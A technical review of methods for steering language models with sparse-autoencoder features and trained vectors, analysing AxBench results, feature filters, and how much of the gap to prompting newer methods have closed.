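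The published averages limit how many concepts can have passed the filter. At layer 20, the scores of all 500 concepts add up to 500 × 0.293 = 146.5. No score can be negative, so the scores of the concepts that passed can't add up to more than this. Those concepts average 0.546, so there are at most about 146.5 / 0.546 ≈ 268 of them, which means the filter removed at least 46% of the concepts. The same calculation for layer 31 shows that at most about 412 concepts passed.

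The real numbers are probably much lower, especially at layer 20. Layer 20 is just under halfway through the 9B model, where most output scores are close to zero. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of random features from all layers, and the strictest AxBench threshold is ten times as high.

A small invented example shows how dropping concepts can distort a comparison. Imagine ten concepts, of which the filter keeps three.

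| Method | Three kept concepts | Seven dropped concepts | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The filtered SAE score is 1.0 and ReFT-r1's usual score is 0.62, so the SAE appears to lead by 0.38. On the three concepts left after filtering, its lead is only 0.1. A developer who might need any of the ten concepts would do better with ReFT-r1.

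The size of this effect on AxBench depends on whether the dropped concepts are also hard for other methods. Some probably are, such as those with vague labels, but ReFT-r1 doesn't depend on the quality of a single SAE feature. Rescoring the other methods on the surviving concepts would answer the question, as would counting each dropped concept as a failure with a score of 0. Under that rule, filtering could never raise the layer 20 score above the original 0.293, because it doesn't raise any concept's score.

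The filter is still useful to someone who can choose what to steer or can use another method. A developer could use the SAE feature where its output score is high and train a vector where it isn't. The paper's title suggests the more ambitious task of choosing the right feature for a given concept, which requires searching among other features, for instance with labelled text or the geometry of neighbouring features.

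Stanford NLP lists the filtered features on the AxBench leaderboard at 0.508, just below ReFT-r1's 0.543, without noting that some concepts are missing. The two averages also cover different settings. On the two 9B settings alone, ReFT-r1 averages 0.516, which makes the methods look nearly equal, but this comparison still doesn't account for the missing concepts.

### An independent test of the filter

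*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the output score on all 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Its unfiltered features scored 0.140, close to the 0.151 that AxBench reports for this setting, so its setup seems to match the original benchmark much better.

They also plotted the average steering score against coverage, the share of concepts that a filter keeps, to show how many concepts were discarded. The score should rise as coverage falls if the filter is useful, while a useless filter gives a roughly flat line at 0.140. The area under the line summarises the filter's performance across all levels of coverage.

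For comparison, Liu and colleagues used their own system, DAFI, in which a language model agent investigates each feature and describes what activates it, what amplifying it promotes, and how the two are related. Another language model call then judges from these descriptions whether the feature is likely to steer towards the concept. Both filters used the same steered answers and scores, so only the choice of features differed.

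DAFI's area was 23.2% larger than the unfiltered baseline's and 30.5% larger than the output score's. The output score's area was therefore about 6% smaller than the baseline's (1.232 / 1.305 ≈ 0.94), so filtering by it was slightly worse on average than not filtering.

The result is poor even though the setting should suit the output score, since layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model, where output features are common. But the area under the curve gives equal weight to mild and strict filtering, so a gain confined to a small part of the curve would barely change it. At layer 20 of the 9B model, nearly all of the improvement came at the strictest threshold. The two papers also test different models. Still, the output score doesn't help in every AxBench setting. DAFI's own gain is small in absolute terms, from 0.140 to an average of about 0.17.

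Liu and colleagues' descriptions also suggest why the output score might fail. They examined 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed their checks. The two descriptions had the same meaning for 29.3% of the features and different but related meanings for another 63.7%. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. They found no supported connection for the remaining 7.0%, which included a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst".

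A feature of the last kind could easily pass the output-score filter if its own word list contained "whilst", and it would then count as a good feature for steering towards progress. DAFI can reject it because its judge is given both the concept's label and the feature's actual effect. The figure of 70.7% for features with different meanings probably overstates the problem for steering. A text full of holiday destinations would still earn a concept rating for tourism, and a language model helped decide which meanings count as the same.

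### Measuring change without a word list

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a filter that doesn't use the logit lens. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. If p₁ to pₖ are the k highest probabilities, they compute

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

ΔC = C with the feature amplified − C without it

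and favour features with the largest change in either direction. Suppose k is 2 and amplifying a feature changes the top probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. C rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so ΔC is 0.51. The paper interprets a rise in C as a loss of confidence, but here the model has become more certain of its first choice. This doesn't affect the selection, because the method ignores the sign of ΔC.

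Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B and steered with 100 features from each. They report that selecting features by ΔC improved steering scores by an average of 52.52% over selecting them by output score. This is surprising because ΔC is even less connected to the concept than the output score. It reflects whether a feature changes the next word, but not which word becomes more likely.

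The way they choose the final features may explain part of the improvement. They rank the features by the size of ΔC, divide them into tiers, test subsets for steering and keep the best subset for each SAE, so the steering results help decide which features are selected. The comparison favours ΔC unless they also test subsets of the features ranked by output score and keep the best. As with the output score, a higher average for the selected features doesn't show what to do about concepts whose features fail.

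Wang and colleagues' 90 SAEs provide broader evidence against choosing features by how easy they are to label. They measured how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its description and compared this interpretability score with steering performance. Across the SAEs, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

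Among features selected by ΔC, the correlation fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective steering features. The selection itself may have caused some of the drop, since a correlation usually weakens when only the best performers remain.

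## Labelled text and geometry as guides to sparse-autoencoder features

A developer who has some texts with a concept and some without can find the SAE feature whose activity best separates the two groups and steer with it, without relying on feature labels. AxBench includes this method as SAE-A. For each concept, Stanford NLP took every feature's highest activation in each training text and kept the feature with the best AUROC.

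| Feature chosen by | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Labelled texts (SAE-A) | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The feature SAE-A selects detects the concept far better than the feature whose label the concept came from, but it doesn't steer better. Their steering scores differ by only 0.008, which is too little to show that SAE-A is worse. But if inaccurate labels were the main reason for the SAEs' low steering scores, selecting a feature that fits the texts much better should have raised them. This was an early sign that choosing features by how well they detect a concept doesn't improve steering.

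### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen also choose features mainly by detection but report much higher steering scores. They use posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, along with the tags users gave their own posts, such as "baseball".

For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The feature counts as predicting a tag if this share exceeds a threshold, which can be anything from 5% to 95%. They then score each pair of feature and tag with a calibrated F1 score:

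F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = [(1 − π₀) / π₀] · [π / (1 − π)]

TP is the number of posts with the tag that the feature finds, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of posts without the tag that it picks out. The share of posts that carry the tag is π. Ordinary F1 has w = 1, which makes scores for common and rare tags hard to compare. The calibrated version gives every tag the score it would have if a share π₀ of posts carried it. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so false positives lower the score sharply.

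Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so that w is about 10. The table compares two invented features.

| | Tagged posts found | Other posts picked out | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 60 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Feature B | 30 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Ordinary F1 prefers feature A, which finds more of the baseball posts. Calibrated F1 prefers feature B, which is rarely wrong.

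The calibration is this strict because users often leave out tags for side topics. Someone may mention Europe in a question tagged only "PhD" and "applications". Penalising false positives favours high thresholds, so a feature has to be active through much of a post to count. The calibration may not be essential, though, because ordinary F1 also worked well in a later run, after Jørgensen and Hansen raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50.

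Three successive filters then drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts, drop features with an output score below 0.001, and keep only the 50 pairs with the highest F1.

To steer, they fix the chosen feature's activation at a value α on every token. If a is the feature's normal activation and d its direction, this amounts to

h′ = h + (α − a)·d

On tokens where the feature is inactive, a is zero and the formula is the same as ordinary steering. For each pair, they try 20 values of α on 20 AlpacaEval instructions. They choose the strength using 15 of the instructions and score it on the other five, repeating this with different random splits.

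### Scores beside LoRA and prompting

The tests used layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores but don't print the averages. They describe the features from several forums as on par with AxBench's LoRA scores. If so, those features scored roughly three to four times as high as AxBench's SAE features on the same model. Prompting still scored higher than the features from several forums.

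The features came close to prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap is in the instruction and fluency ratings. In one example, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature was asked to translate "good evening" into French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned the user about excessive drinking, and the response scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it suits production use.

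They chose a steering strength for each pair, and they also claim, mistakenly, that AxBench used a single strength for all features. According to Stanford NLP's paper, AxBench chose the factor "independently for every concept", and each concept has its own feature, so separate strengths can't explain the improvement.

They also ran a control experiment, steering with 100 random features and the original Neuronpedia labels, and got scores close to AxBench's. Most of their gain must therefore come from the choice of features and concepts rather than the test setup. Arad and colleagues' new setup, by contrast, had raised scores considerably even without a filter.

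In ablation experiments, dropping the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly. The selected features steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the method does more than improve the labels.

Sparsity made little difference either. The main tests used sparse SAEs, with about 10 features active per token, while AxBench used denser ones because Neuronpedia had already labelled them. Jørgensen and Hansen interpret Wang and colleagues' results as showing that interpretability and steering are most closely linked in sparse SAEs. But denser SAEs steered about as well in Jørgensen and Hansen's own tests, so AxBench's choice of SAE probably doesn't explain its low scores.

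It's less clear why Jørgensen and Hansen's features steer well when SAE-A's don't. SAE-A selects features using only their highest activation, so it can choose one that responds to a single word. Jørgensen and Hansen require a feature to be active on at least 5% of a post's tokens, which should favour features that follow a topic over those that respond to a word. No experiment tests this explanation, and the two methods were also tested on different concepts.

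Some of the ratings look unreliable. A "training" feature made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", and an "ornithology" feature made it describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird, but the judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. It was too generous elsewhere, giving full marks for instruction-following to a list of dinosaur-themed names for a video channel about applying to graduate school. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear bias.

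### Requested concepts and chosen concepts

AxBench requires each method to steer towards a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's method searches all pairs of features and tags and steers only towards the tags in the best 50 pairs. As with the output-score filter, the average therefore excludes concepts without a good feature. Several of the 50 pairs can also share the same tag.

The two tests are useful for different purposes. A developer who needs the model to mention weddings needs to know how well a method steers towards weddings, and a high average for 50 well-matched pairs doesn't help if weddings aren't among them. Such an average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether any SAE features do what their labels describe, since successful steering confirms that a feature influences the output in the expected way. Jørgensen and Hansen see their method mainly as a tool for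 this kind of research.

This difference affects the comparison with LoRA most. LoRA's scores come from AxBench's concepts, many of which are long and awkward, while the features steer towards short tags such as "alcohol". Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to simpler labels. Prompting doesn't use SAE features, so its improvement suggests that the tags are easier concepts and that LoRA would probably score higher on them too.

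For a fair test, researchers could fix a list of tags in advance, steer towards each one with its best feature, and train LoRA on the same tags. DiffMean would be a simpler baseline, because the posts used to select a feature are enough to compute a DiffMean vector.

The method's settings also needed tuning, which Jørgensen and Hansen did by hand on layer 32 and seven of the forums, using the concept ratings. They did not tune on layer 17 or the other four forums, so the results there are better evidence of how well the method works. They did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

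### Adding a feature's neighbours

A concept may be spread over many SAE features, so several methods combine a hundred or more. These methods rank features by how differently the features activate on texts with and without the desired behaviour, then add up the directions of the top k, weighted by average activation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) argues that taking the top k is a poor way to choose features.

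Raising k from 100 to 1,500 helped at first, but success rates then levelled off or fell. Another test kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets beat the original top 100. This is only weak evidence that those sets are better, because with 32 attempts a few may win by luck. Testing the winning sets on fresh prompts would settle whether they are.

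Liu and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each behaviour and compared its direction with the features' directions. Highly ranked features were usually the most similar to the probe, but some features far down the ranking were similar too. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several related features. For example, an SAE might divide weddings into separate features for brides, vows and receptions, and a ranking could put only the brides feature near the top.

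Their method, NIFS, looks for these missing parts. The probe serves only for the analysis, and the method itself selects features by their similarity to other features:

1. Take the top 2k features as a pool.
2. Starting from the highest rank, add a feature to the core set, along with its closest neighbours in the pool by cosine similarity.
3. Stop when the core features and neighbours together number k.
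4. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its highest similarity to any core feature.

With k = 100 and four neighbours per core feature, the final set has 20 core features and 80 neighbours if none overlap. A feature ranked 60th would be included only if it were a neighbour of a core feature.

The experiments covered three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicted what the model had learned, turning a film review positive, and avoiding toxic language. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four ways of ranking the features. The mean-difference column gives the results for a vector computed much like DiffMean.

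| Task and model | No steering | Mean difference | Top k | NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text, Llama-2-7B | 38.1 | 63.6 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
| Supplied text, Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 60.3 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| Positive reviews, Llama-2-7B | 38.2 | 45.0 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Positive reviews, Gemma-2-2B | 38.5 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Avoiding toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 62.8 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Avoiding toxicity, Gemma-2-2B | 62.5 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 74.2 |

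NIFS improved results in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the sets of SAE features and the mean-difference vector was larger, with the sets doing better in five of the six rows. In AxBench, single features scored below DiffMean. Combining many features may help, though the tasks also differ greatly from AxBench's.

The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, came from one ranking on Llama's toxicity task. Liu and colleagues report that this ranking made the model produce meaningless text at higher values of k. Such text is rarely toxic, so it usually scores as a success. They used a small k in this case to limit this problem, and their fluency measure hardly changed, but the gain still deserves some caution.

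Similarity seems to help somewhat. On the toxicity task with Gemma-2-2B, replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool lowered success by 2 to 6 points compared with NIFS. But the examples don't clearly show that close neighbours share a meaning. A feature for anger had neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotions, with cosine similarities of only about 0.2. A feature for medical test results had a closer neighbour, at 0.44, that responded to punctuation. Since NIFS weights neighbours by similarity, it would give the profanity feature less weight than the punctuation feature. The labels may be wrong, or similar directions may have different roles.

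The paper doesn't compare NIFS with prompting, so its gains can't be translated into a share of the gap that AxBench found.

### Predicting how hard to push

A developer who has chosen a feature still has to find a suitable steering factor. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone how strongly a feature needs to be pushed. They studied features related to refusing harmful requests and defined the cost of steering with a feature f as

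α* = the smallest α for which B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10

B is the share of 100 test prompts that the model refuses, so a feature's cost is the lowest factor that raises B by at least 10 percentage points. The eight positive factors tested ranged from 0.25 to 20.

The main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. If two unit directions have cosine similarity c, adding α times one of them to an activation raises the activation's projection on the other by αc, or by 2 when α = 5 and c = 0.4. Steering with a feature in a crowded region therefore also raises the projection on many neighbouring features. If these also promote refusal, a smaller α should be enough to produce it.

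The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and α* among features that reached the target. A negative value means features in crowded regions needed smaller factors.

| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 77% | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | −0.125 |
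| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | about 0 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the relationship weakens towards the end of a model, but the figures don't show a steady decline. The correlation grows stronger between layers 20 and 22 of the 2B model and between the two Llama layers. At layer 24 of the 2B model, the activations were longer, so the same factors made the steering about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22, and the output broke down. The weak result at layer 24 may therefore have little to do with geometry.

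For the larger SAE on the 2B model, neighbour density predicted α* better than a small steering test, in which the change in refusals at a factor of 1 had a correlation of only −0.339 with α*. Developers can therefore use geometry to help decide which features to try first.

It can't yet replace the search for a factor. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict α* itself, their model explained at most 7% of the variation. They attribute this to the coarse list of factors, since many features had the same α*. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target needed a factor of 2, 3 or 5. Trying all three would be easy, so even a perfect prediction would save little work there.

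The explanation about neighbours has some support. On the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. However, the researchers computed this direction from the selected features, so a feature close to many of the others would score well almost automatically. If a concept's neighbours are unrelated to it, a crowded region might be a disadvantage, because steering would bring in unrelated content.

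The refusal counts are also rough, because Khan and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot". This method caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge found in a sample of 160 answers. They argue that the real correlations are therefore probably stronger, which would follow if the missed refusals were spread evenly across features. But if some features mainly produce polite refusals without a stock phrase, they will look harder to steer than they are, which could distort the correlation in either direction.

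Like Liu and colleagues, they don't compare steering with prompting. They also left side effects for later work, and the smallest factor that has an effect may not give the best answers.

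## How much of the gap has been closed

Most of the steering methods developed since January 2025 have AxBench scores on the same two Gemma-2 models, so they can be roughly compared. On the 9B model, a single vector trained with RePS closes 59% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting at layer 20 and 33% at layer 31. On the 2B model, it scores higher than prompting at layer 10 and lower at layer 20. HyperSteer matches prompting on concepts from its training set and reaches 80% to 86% of prompting's score on new ones.

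Some features of AxBench exaggerate the remaining gap, and others understate it. The most important may be that it tunes the strength of every steering vector but tries only one prompt.

### The scores in one table

Each column except the last covers one of AxBench's four concept lists, named after the SAE layer that supplied it. Single vectors act at that layer, while LoRA and LoReFT act at four layers for every list. The last column lists departures from AxBench's original data and test.

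| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | – |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – |
| SAE feature, by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | – |
| Plain vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | – |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | Trained on pairs of answers |
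| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | Trained on pairs of answers |
| LoRA with RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | Trained on pairs of answers |
| LoReFT with RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | Trained on pairs of answers |
| Prompt-only vector, preference objective | 0.803 | – | 0.905 | – | Trained on pairs of answers |
| HyperSteer, held-in | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – | Trained on 16,000 concepts |
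| HyperSteer, held-out | – | 0.608 | 0.934 | – | Other test concepts; prompting scores 0.762 and 1.091 |
| FLAS, held-out | – | 1.015 | 1.113 | – | Other test concepts; answers of up to 256 tokens |
| SAE features, strictest filter | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 | Fewer concepts; another judge, scoring rule and set of instructions |

FLAS appears in the layer 20 columns because Jin and colleagues compared it with HyperSteer's scores at that layer. The table leaves out Jørgensen and Hansen's results because they plot their scores without giving the numbers, and because they steer at layers 17 and 32.

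Prompting's scores all come from the original benchmark, AxBench, and match it to the third decimal. A new run would have given slightly different numbers because the models' output is partly random, so Wu and colleagues evidently never ran RePS and prompting side by side on Gemma-2. The two methods were also tested on different instructions. Arad and colleagues point out that AxBench's developers did not release the ten instructions they drew for each concept, so later researchers had to draw their own.

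The layer 31 results are a poor guide to what steering can do, because a developer can choose the layer and would have little reason to choose this one. LoReFT scored 0.764 there in January 2025, and no single vector acting at that layer has come near it since. At the better layer of each model, the RePS vector leads prompting by 0.058 points on the 2B model and trails it by 0.183 on the 9B.

### The share closed since ReFT-r1

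The share of the gap that a new method closes is

share = (new score − old score) / (prompting score − old score)

At layer 20 of the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and prompting scored 1.075. RePS scored 0.892, closing 59% of that gap. The plain vector trained with the language-modelling objective scored 0.788, so better training of the vector accounts for 36 of the 59 percentage points and the preference objective for the other 23.

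| Setting | Gap left by ReFT-r1 | Closed by better training | Closed by preferences | Total closed | RePS as a share of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.065 | 46% | 143% | 189% | 108% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.222 | 27% | 17% | 44% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.445 | 36% | 23% | 59% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.671 | 27% | 7% | 33% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | – | – | – | – | 83% |
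| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | – | – | – | – | 82% |

A total above 100% means that RePS outperformed prompting. The 189% at layer 10 of the 2B model is so high mainly because ReFT-r1 was already close to prompting there. RePS needed only 0.065 points to match prompting and gained 0.123, less than half of what it gained at layer 20 of the 9B model.

One such figure can distort an average. The four Gemma-2 shares average 81%, but averaging the scores first and then calculating the share gives 50%. The lower figure is the better summary because it weights each setting by the size of its gap. Better training accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points, and the preference objective accounts for the other 20.

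The share of the gap closed depends as much on the starting point as on the averaging. It rises to 73% when measured from DiffMean instead of ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 contributed 46 of those percentage points, better training of the plain vector added 16, and the preference objective added 11. By this measure, more than half of the progress had already been made when AxBench came out.

However, DiffMean may be an unfairly low starting point. According to Stanford NLP, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers that contain the concept, while the Gemma model wrote those that don't. The average difference between the two groups therefore includes differences between the two models' prose. The instructions also differ. For a mathematical concept, every text with the concept answers a maths problem, while about 70% of the texts without it answer ordinary requests. DiffMean cannot separate these differences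 from the concept, so its vector pushes the model towards all of them. Computing DiffMean from two answers to the same instruction, as in the RePS training data, would at least remove the difference in instructions.

### Larger models

ReFT-r1 has no scores on Gemma-3, so the share of the gap closed since ReFT-r1 can't be calculated for those models. The RePS vector's score as a percentage of prompting's is a cruder measure, but it can be compared across models. It is 82% or 83% in four of the six settings, on models from 2B to 27B. This agreement must be partly coincidental, since the Gemma-3 tests used longer answers, fewer concepts and different training data. Still, these figures don't suggest that steering is catching up as models grow. The gap in points widens with model size in those four settings, from 0.125 on the 2B model to 0.183, 0.256 and 0.278 on the larger ones.

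The preference objective, RePS, closes little of the gap to prompting on the larger models. On Gemma-3-12B, the language-modelling vector trailed prompting by 0.267 points, and RePS closed 0.011 of that gap, or 4%. On the 27B model, the gap was 0.319 points, and RePS closed 0.041 of it, or 13%.

### Hypernetworks and filtered features

On held-in concepts, HyperSteer closes 105% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting on the 2B model and 104% on the 9B, so it effectively ties with prompting. The same percentage can't be calculated for held-out concepts, the harder test, because ReFT-r1 has no score on them. HyperSteer's held-out score is 80% of prompting's on the 2B model and 86% on the 9B. These shortfalls of 0.15 to 0.16 points are about eight times the standard error of such a difference, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

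FLAS reports 133% of prompting's held-out score on the 2B model and 102% on the 9B, but its answers were up to twice as long as the ones scored for prompting.

The filtered SAE features reach 51% of prompting's score at layer 20 of the 9B model and 44% at layer 31. Their share of the gap depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting point | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's SAE features | 40% | 35% |
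| Unfiltered features in the new setup | 32% | 12% |
| ReFT-r1 | −19% | 10% |

The negative share means that the filtered features still score below ReFT-r1. Comparing them with unfiltered features in the same setup gives the fairest estimate of the filter's effect, but 32% and 12% are probably still too high. This is because prompting was not tested in the new setup, whose scoring rule can raise a method's score but not lower it, and because the filter drops the concepts whose features fail.

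Jørgensen and Hansen describe the features from several forums as on par with AxBench's LoRA, which would put them at about 55% of AxBench's original prompting scores. But prompting scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's short tags than on AxBench's labels, so the features' scores must be less than 55% of prompting's on those tags.

### How much could be chance

The error in a share depends on the size of the gap. If the three scores each have an independent standard error of e, the standard error of a share s is approximately

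e · √(1 + s² + (1 − s)²) / gap

If single answers have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, as assumed earlier, an average over 2,500 answers has a standard error of 0.014. For RePS at layer 20 of the 9B model, the share s is 0.59 and the gap is 0.445, so the share has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which makes it fairly reliable. At layer 10 of the 2B model, where the share is 189%, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 50 percentage points, so the result shows little more than that RePS did better than prompting.

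These errors are probably somewhat too small. The five scored answers for each concept use the same vector and steering factor, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The 2,500 answers therefore contain less information than 2,500 independent ones would.

On Gemma-3, with about 500 answers per score, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.044. Both of RePS's leads over the language-modelling vector are smaller than that. The gaps to prompting, 0.256 and 0.278, are about six times the standard error, so prompting's lead on these models is real.

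Retraining the same vector also changes the result. Wu and colleagues made three runs in each of two settings, and the results differed by up to 0.05. But they used one random seed for all the main experiments, citing limited computing resources and the randomness already present in the answers and the judge's ratings.

The 0.05 variation between repeats doesn't apply directly to the main scores, because the repeats seem to have used the development set of only three concepts. If the variation is independent across concepts, it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of concepts, to about 0.004 for 500 concepts and 0.009 for 100.

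The choice of training settings is a greater worry. Wu and colleagues picked these settings by their scores on the three development concepts and then used them for every vector in the main test. For example, a lucky score on the development concepts could have led them to a poor learning rate, which would have affected all 500 concepts in the same direction. Averaging over more concepts can't remove this error, but repeating the whole search with other development concepts would show how large it is.

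### Five instructions to choose a factor

AxBench picks the steering factor for each concept by its average score on five answers. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the average has a standard error of 0.31. This is probably larger than the true difference between neighbouring factors, so AxBench must often miss the best one. Because it scores the chosen factor on five other instructions, these misses can only lower the steering scores. Prompting has no factor to choose, so this step makes the gap between steering and prompting look larger than it is.

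The "oracle" score on the Wizwand leaderboard is 1.022, compared with 0.877 for the usual procedure, which gives an idea of the most that better selection could add. A score of 1.022 would close 88% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting at layer 20 of the 9B model.

But choosing the best factor in hindsight also inflates the score by chance. If three factors were equally good, the highest of their five-answer averages would exceed their true score by about 0.26 points on average, which is more than the oracle's advantage of 0.145.

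Other results suggest that the loss is small. The learned-factor vectors in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* need no selection, and they scored 0.886 in this setting, compared with 0.892 for RePS. Jørgensen and Hansen chose each factor on 15 instructions instead of five, which cuts the standard error from 0.31 to 0.18. Their randomly chosen SAE features still scored about the same as AxBench's. But weak features may have little to gain from a better factor, so their result is only limited evidence about trained vectors.

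### One model as author and judge

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the training answers that contain the concept, writes the prompts for the prompting baseline, and rates the results. If it rates text in its own style higher, as Sun and colleagues suspect, trained methods have an advantage and the gap looks smaller than it is.

HyperSteer scores better after training on GPT-4o-mini's answers than on Gemma's. This could be because the judge is biased toward answers like GPT-4o-mini's or because Gemma's answers are worse. Telling these explanations apart would require a second judge from a different company.

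A modest preference would inflate the share only slightly. If it added 0.05 points to both ReFT-r1 and RePS at layer 20 of the 9B model, removing it would lower the share closed from 59% to 53% (0.262 / 0.495). The difference between the two methods would stay the same, but ReFT-r1's distance to prompting would grow by 0.05.

The three roles also make the scores depend unusually heavily on how GPT-4o-mini interprets each label. Many of AxBench's labels are vague, such as "specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases or contexts". GPT-4o-mini interprets this phrase for the training examples and the prompt, then again when it rates the answers. Trained vectors and prompting benefit from this shared interpretation, but SAE features don't. Some of the SAE features' deficit may therefore come from a mismatch between what a feature represents and how GPT-4o-mini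 interprets its label.

The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave concept ratings of 0 to answers that clearly matched the concept. If such mistakes were equally common for every method, they wouldn't affect the share of the gap closed. For example, wrongly failing 10% of all answers would lower every score by 10%, and the factor of 0.9 would cancel out of the formula.

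The judge's mistakes probably don't affect every method equally. A prompted model is given the concept in words and tends to use those words. A steered model is more likely to express the concept indirectly, like the model that drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" when steered with a "training" feature. An overly literal judge would fail to recognize the concept in more of the steered answers, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

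Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear bias in the judge, but their small student trial is weak evidence. They call the judge GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another, so they may not have tested the model that produced AxBench's scores. They suggest showing the judge a few rated examples, since AxBench gives it only written instructions.

### A single untested prompt

AxBench uses one prompt per concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, without testing it on sample instructions, comparing it with alternatives or rewriting it. For steering vectors, it makes 14 attempts at each concept and keeps the one that does best on five instructions. An equivalent procedure for prompting would generate 14 prompts per concept and choose among them in the same way.

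The request used to generate the prompt also fits the scoring poorly. It calls for responses that mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context", but the judge deducts points from answers that ignore the question. The request also includes no instruction to make answers fluent or useful. GPT-4o-mini may add such advice on its own, and the request allows it to include examples, but a developer who knew the scoring rule would write something different.

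The results on suppression show how much a small change to a prompt can matter. In the test with 20 rules about the form of an answer, Wu and colleagues placed the same kind of instruction either before or after the user's message:

| Model | Instruction before the message | Instruction after the message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.843 | 1.034 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.924 | 1.220 | 0.296 |
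| Gemma-3-12B | 0.769 | 0.815 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.041 |

The steering test uses only the position before the message, which did worse on all four models. Placement may matter less for adding a concept than for suppressing a habit, so these differences don't carry over directly. But they show that a model's prompting score can depend on placement.

A better prompt would lower the share of the gap that each method has closed. If it raised the prompting score by 0.10 points at layer 20 of the 9B model, RePS would have closed 48% of the gap instead of 59%. A gain of only 0.06 at layer 10 of the 2B model would erase RePS's lead there. Even smaller gains would break HyperSteer's tie with prompting on held-in concepts, where it leads by 0.011 and 0.016 points.

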